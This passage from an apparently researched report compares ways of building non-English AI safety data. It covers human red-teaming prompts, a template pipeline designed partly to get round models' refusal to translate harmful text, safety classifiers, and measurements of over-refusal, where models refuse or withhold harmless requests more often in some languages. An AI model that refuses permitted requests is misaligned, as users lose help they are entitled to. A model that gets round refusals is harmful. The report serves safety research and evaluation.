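More or better safety data could probably close most of the gap in languages that a model already understands and writes well. The full RefusEU training set did this for the 70B model in Slovenian. Llama-3-8B's results suggest that this can also work in Swahili, even though Swahili has much less text online. In such cases, a lab can improve safety without waiting for a better base model.

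Safety data can also reduce harmful answers in a language that a model understands but writes badly, though it can't make the remaining answers useful. Qwen-3-8B would need more Swahili text in pretraining, or other training in writing Swahili, before it could give a Swahili speaker a clear refusal or a helpful answer.

The case for better pretraining is strongest in languages such as Bashkir and Tajik, where a model hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on a few thousand refusals might teach the model to refuse certain words or topics without teaching it what makes a request harmful. This is partly a guess, because Ivanova did not train a model on safety data in these languages, and the poor results for Igbo and Kamba in *The Language Barrier* came from machine-translated data. An experiment that combined extra pretraining with safety data checked by native speakers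 would give a much clearer answer.

A lab could get a rough idea of whether a model lacks safety training or language ability by asking it to translate the harmful test prompts into English. A model that translates a Swahili prompt correctly and refuses the English version, but answers the Swahili one, probably needs more safety training. If it can't translate the prompt, it probably needs to learn more Swahili first.

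## Which ways of making non-English safety data work, and at what cost?

Even methods that need very little human work can make models safer in languages other than English. Models trained on prompts that software wrote, translated and checked gave far fewer unsafe answers, including in languages missing from their training data. They also became worse at mathematics, and some refused more harmless requests. These projects used different models, languages and tests, so their results allow only a rough comparison between methods.

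### Prompts written by people

The best-known human-written safety data in several languages is the Aya red-teaming set, which Cohere released in 2024. Its contributors wrote harmful prompts in eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, and marked each harm as global or local. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues introduced the set in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, where they also trained a model in six languages. The model gave fewer harmful answers of both kinds, with little loss in general performance.

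Human red-teaming is hard to extend to more languages. Neuwinger and colleagues, who built the MSafeTemp collection at ETH Zurich, accept that it gives the highest quality, but note that it rarely covers low-resource languages at scale because recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive.

The Aya prompts are also becoming less useful as a test. Before Neuwinger and colleagues trained their four chat models, three of them already gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the Aya prompts, while their rates on one of MSafeTemp's tests ranged from 2.3% to 15.9%. The two tests used different graders, and developers may have trained on the Aya prompts since 2024, so the difference does not prove that MSafeTemp's prompts are harder.

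### Templates that software can translate

MSafeTemp replaces human writers with a template method, designed partly to get round language models' refusal to translate harmful text. It works in five steps:

1. Google's open model Gemma 4 finds the few words that make an English prompt harmful. It replaces each with a labelled slot that names only the type of thing removed.
2. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense and that filling the slots could restore the original harm.
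3. Gemma translates the text around the slots. If the judge finds a mistake, Gemma corrects only the faulty words, in up to three rounds.
4. Gemma writes two paraphrases of each translated template.
5. Gemma fills the slots in the target language with generic harmful terms, local terms or harmless ones, and the judge checks the finished prompts.

The local terms come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events and institutions. Gemma wrote the cards and another model checked them. People reviewed only the cards for a few languages the researchers knew. Each card in the main collection has 19 to 68 terms. The judge rejects a term that doesn't suit the sentence, for example because it would swap the victim and the perpetrator of a historical event.

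The harmless versions were harder to make than the harmful ones. The judge rejected about 1% of the generic harmful prompts but nearly half of the harmless ones. On the test set, about three-quarters of the rejected harmless prompts were still unsafe. Local terms were even harder to use because they fit only 28% of the templates.

The main collection has about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, all from 2,500 English seed prompts. That is roughly 720 prompts per seed, so the collection varies much more in wording than in subject. A harm missing from the seeds is unlikely to appear in any language.

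Early versions of the judge sometimes explained that a prompt was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict, which caused most of the early rejections. The researchers solved this by asking the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement and combining the answers in code. They also dropped an automatic grammar check after an audit of the German data found that most of the check's corrections were unnecessary and some introduced errors.

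### What the template prompts revealed about existing models

Neuwinger and colleagues also applied the method to 200 prompts from HarmBench, a public English test set, and produced versions in 60 languages. These are the results for six open models. The first four columns give unsafe response rates:

| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
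|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |

An English-only test would have made Olmo look almost perfectly safe. Llama was least safe in English, but part of its gap comes from the template process. Its unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 8.0% when the prompts were rewritten in English, before any translation. Comparing 8.0% with 5.3% is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of language.

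The localised prompts usually produced fewer unsafe answers than the generic ones, but Neuwinger and colleagues argue that they are still valuable because they reveal different failures. In a test of two models, fewer than half of the requests that drew unsafe answers did so in both the generic and localised versions. Of the failures that appeared in only one version, about 45% were in the localised one.

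That evidence is weaker than it looks, because models often answer one version of a template unsafely and refuse another that differs only in its generic terms. Two sets of generic prompts would therefore also reveal different failures, with each set drawing the unsafe answer in about half of the mismatches. To show that local terms have a distinct effect, the researchers would need to compare the overlap between local and generic failures with the overlap between the failures from two generic sets.

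### What happened when models trained on the templates

The researchers trained the models on about 409,000 safety examples, roughly half of them harmless, and 1.85 million general ones. Gemma generated the refusals and the helpful answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used DPO on each model's own answers. The table shows the results for four chat models before and after both stages. The safety figures are averages over HarmBench's 60 languages, and the mathematics scores are from GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

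| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer on this test. The HarmBench seeds were not in the training data, but the same template process produced the training and test prompts, so some of the gain may come from familiar wording. On a separate test of toxic writing, Apertus-8B and Llama did slightly worse after training.

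The loss in mathematics may come mostly from the general training examples, which Neuwinger and colleagues suspect were worse than those the original developers had used. Their other experiments support this explanation. They trained five base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on the safety examples alone, and mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose in four. A lab with good general training data might therefore avoid much of the loss. Confirming the explanation would require training the chat models on the general examples alone.

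The change in over-refusal depends on the model and the test. Llama refused about as many of MSafeTemp's harmless prompts as before, but its refusals on OR-Bench, an English test, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since an LLM judge labeled about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts harmful. Apertus-8B's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

Adding DPO after fine-tuning reduced over-refusal. Llama's refusal rate on MSafeTemp's harmless prompts fell from 14.1% to 5.3%, and Olmo's fell from 28.4% to 19.8%. In the data for Apertus-8B, about 91% of the DPO pairs concerned harmless requests, because the fine-tuned model rarely gave an unsafe answer that could serve as the rejected answer in a pair. A supplier that delivers only harmful prompts and refusals would leave out the harmless prompts needed to reduce over-refusal this way.

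The safety training also carried over to 16 languages that were not in the training data. In those languages, the average unsafe response rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus-8B and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. But Apertus-8B's rate in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. The Amharic figure may be unreliable, because at least one of the averages for the trained Olmo model includes a language with fewer than 30 graded answers.

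The human check on the data is small. Safety specialists returned 15 sets of ratings in 11 languages, with one or two sets per language. They endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the other 16%. The prompts scored 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness overall but only 3.38 in Greek. Ten of the 11 languages are European and the other is Chinese, so the check provides no evidence about the quality of the Yoruba or Bengali prompts.

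On the MultiJail test, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of non-English prompts before extra training and 0.9% after training on MSafeTemp. A public version trained on RefusEU gave almost no unsafe answers. However, RefusEU teaches the model only to refuse, and MultiJail has no harmless prompts to show how often the model refuses when it should answer.

### Data for safety classifiers

A safety classifier has a simpler task than a chatbot because it only has to label text. In *CREST*, two researchers at the Indian company Repello AI tested how few languages a classifier's training data needs. They started with XLM-R, a small language model that can process 100 languages. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents them, and chose one or two well-resourced languages from each. They then translated 30,000 human-labelled English examples into the 12 chosen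 languages other than English.

The larger version of CREST, with about 0.5 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 86.3 on six English safety tests. On translations of those tests into 11 languages that were not in its training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala, it scored between 82.6 and 86.3. In five European languages it was within one point of a similarly sized PolyGuard classifier, although PolyGuard's training corpus is nearly five times as large.

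Data in the target language made little difference in a smaller experiment. In Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7, compared with 83.9 for one trained on Hindi. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored 86.1, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. Both languages are related to Hindi, and their training data was machine-translated, so better local data might have helped more.

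These scores overstate how well CREST would work in practice. Software translated both the training data and most of the non-English tests, so the classifier may be accustomed to the style of translated text. Some tests also contain only harmful prompts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts with alarming words, CREST scored 69.8, while flagging everything would score about 62 on the standard version.

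CREST also did worse on text collected within different cultures. The larger version scored 56.8 on a test called Cultural Kaleidoscope, while the smaller version scored 69.4 and DuoGuard, another small classifier, scored 76.6. The CREST paper links this weakness to the use of machine translation.

Local data may help with that problem. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that the CultureGuard classifier, trained on data in nine languages, did better on non-English tests than classifiers trained on translated English data. Native speakers checked its culturally adapted examples. The review also describes LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore whose developers found that simply adding translated training data made it worse.

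SEALGuard was trained on local and translated prompts in nine languages used in South-East Asia. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it was 48% better than Meta's LlamaGuard at stopping harmful prompts. But its training data comes from SEALSBench, which is also used as a test. If the comparison used other prompts from SEALSBench, SEALGuard would have had an advantage over a classifier that had never seen similar data.

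### When fewer examples are better

A Hindi project described in the review used a very large language model to translate preference data, leaving code, formulas and web addresses intact, and then removed translations with low quality scores. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as, or better than, training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

This finding may not apply fully to safety. The project appears to be the selective-translation study that used Google's translation service for its unsafe examples. Those examples made up only about 5% of its data, and removing broken code or formulas would improve general answers but not refusals.

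Another project in the review provides better evidence about refusals. Its researchers trained open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered data raised some models' unsafe response rates by up to 16.6 percentage points. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous refusals in borderline cases, and removing those made the increase smaller. A buyer could ask for a sample of the borderline answers first, because a supplier's total number of examples doesn't show whether they are ambiguous.

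Some methods need no new examples in the target language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe projects that edit a small share of a model's weights, or move layers from a safer model into one that knows the language better. These methods can reduce unsafe answers without retraining, but they require a model that is already safe in some language, and researchers still need good test data in the target language to check whether the change worked.

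### Translating the user's message instead

A company can also translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the translation, which requires no safety training data in the user's language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of toxic text in which this approach did better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

*CREST* reports that its larger classifier scored 81.8 on the original South Asian texts in the IndicSafe test. WalledGuard-C, an English-only classifier of about the same size, scored 88.1 on English translations of those texts. The original texts may be easier to translate than messages typed by ordinary users, because human translators prepared them.

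The drawback is that translation errors affect every use of the product. If the software turns a request to hot-wire a car into one about warming it up, the classifier will receive a harmless question, however good its English training data was. Translating also takes time and computing power. And it helps only the classifier, so the chatbot still needs training on when to refuse in the user's language.

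### Which languages lose the most usefulness

Safety training can make answers less helpful without causing outright refusals. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure this loss in six languages. They compared four open models with copies from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Both versions answered harmless prompts that look risky, and an LLM judge chose the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons won by the modified copy, with ties counting as half.

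This table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the cost was than in English:

| Language | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| Average | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

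Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently has greater drawbacks for speakers of other languages, but their results show this for only two of the four models. They argue that the drawbacks are smaller for Qwen3 because its safety training often fails to take effect outside English. Yet Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in both English and Thai, and to only 3.5% in Chinese.

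A cost of 50% on this measure would mean that the original model and the copy with its refusals removed were equally helpful. Gemma's cost averaged about 17% in English and 39% in Thai, so the judge preferred the original in both languages. Removing refusals may have damaged the copy in other ways. The original Gemma had a smaller advantage in Thai, which is not quite the same as a loss of usefulness.

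On 100 of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, Gemma refused 22 in English, 37 in Chinese and 53 in Vietnamese, while the altered copy refused none. On ordinary requests, the average cost gap between English and the other languages fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. So for these two models, the difference between languages is mostly in requests that resemble harmful ones. When both versions answered, one was preferred mainly because it gave more practical or complete information.

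Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model on data that differed in only 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one version and ordinary instructions in several languages for the other. With the safety data, the loss of helpfulness in borderline answers was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The experiment did not include safety data in other languages, so it can't show whether adding such data would spread the loss more evenly.

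### The methods compared

The scores below come from different tests and are not a ranking.

| Method | Human effort | Languages reached | Measured gain | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompts (Aya) | People write and label the prompts | 8, with training in 6 | Fewer harmful answers, both global and local | Slow and expensive to extend |
| Templates (MSafeTemp) | Specialists check a small sample | 44 in the collection, 60 tested | Unsafe answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4% for Apertus-8B | Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo refused far more harmless prompts |
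| Large, mostly translated corpus (PolyGuard) | People verify translations | 17 | F1 of about 85 to 87 in five European languages for a small classifier | Needs 1.91 million examples |
| Translation into a few chosen languages (CREST) | People label the English examples | 13 in training, 100 supported | F1 of 83 to 86 in 11 languages outside the training data | Weak on text collected within local cultures |
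| Cultural adaptation by software (CultureGuard) | Native speakers check the data | 9 | Better than classifiers trained on translated English | Keeps Western categories of harm |
| Local and translated prompts (SEALGuard) | People collect local prompts | 9 | 48% better than LlamaGuard at stopping harmful prompts | Needs local sources for each region |
| Filtered translation (Hindi project) | Little, since software filters the data | 1 | 40,000 examples matched 200,000 unfiltered ones | Needs a very large translation model, and the gain may not apply to refusals |
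| Translating the user's message | None for each new language | Any that software translates well | Better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, for toxic text | Extra delay, and translation errors can hide harm |
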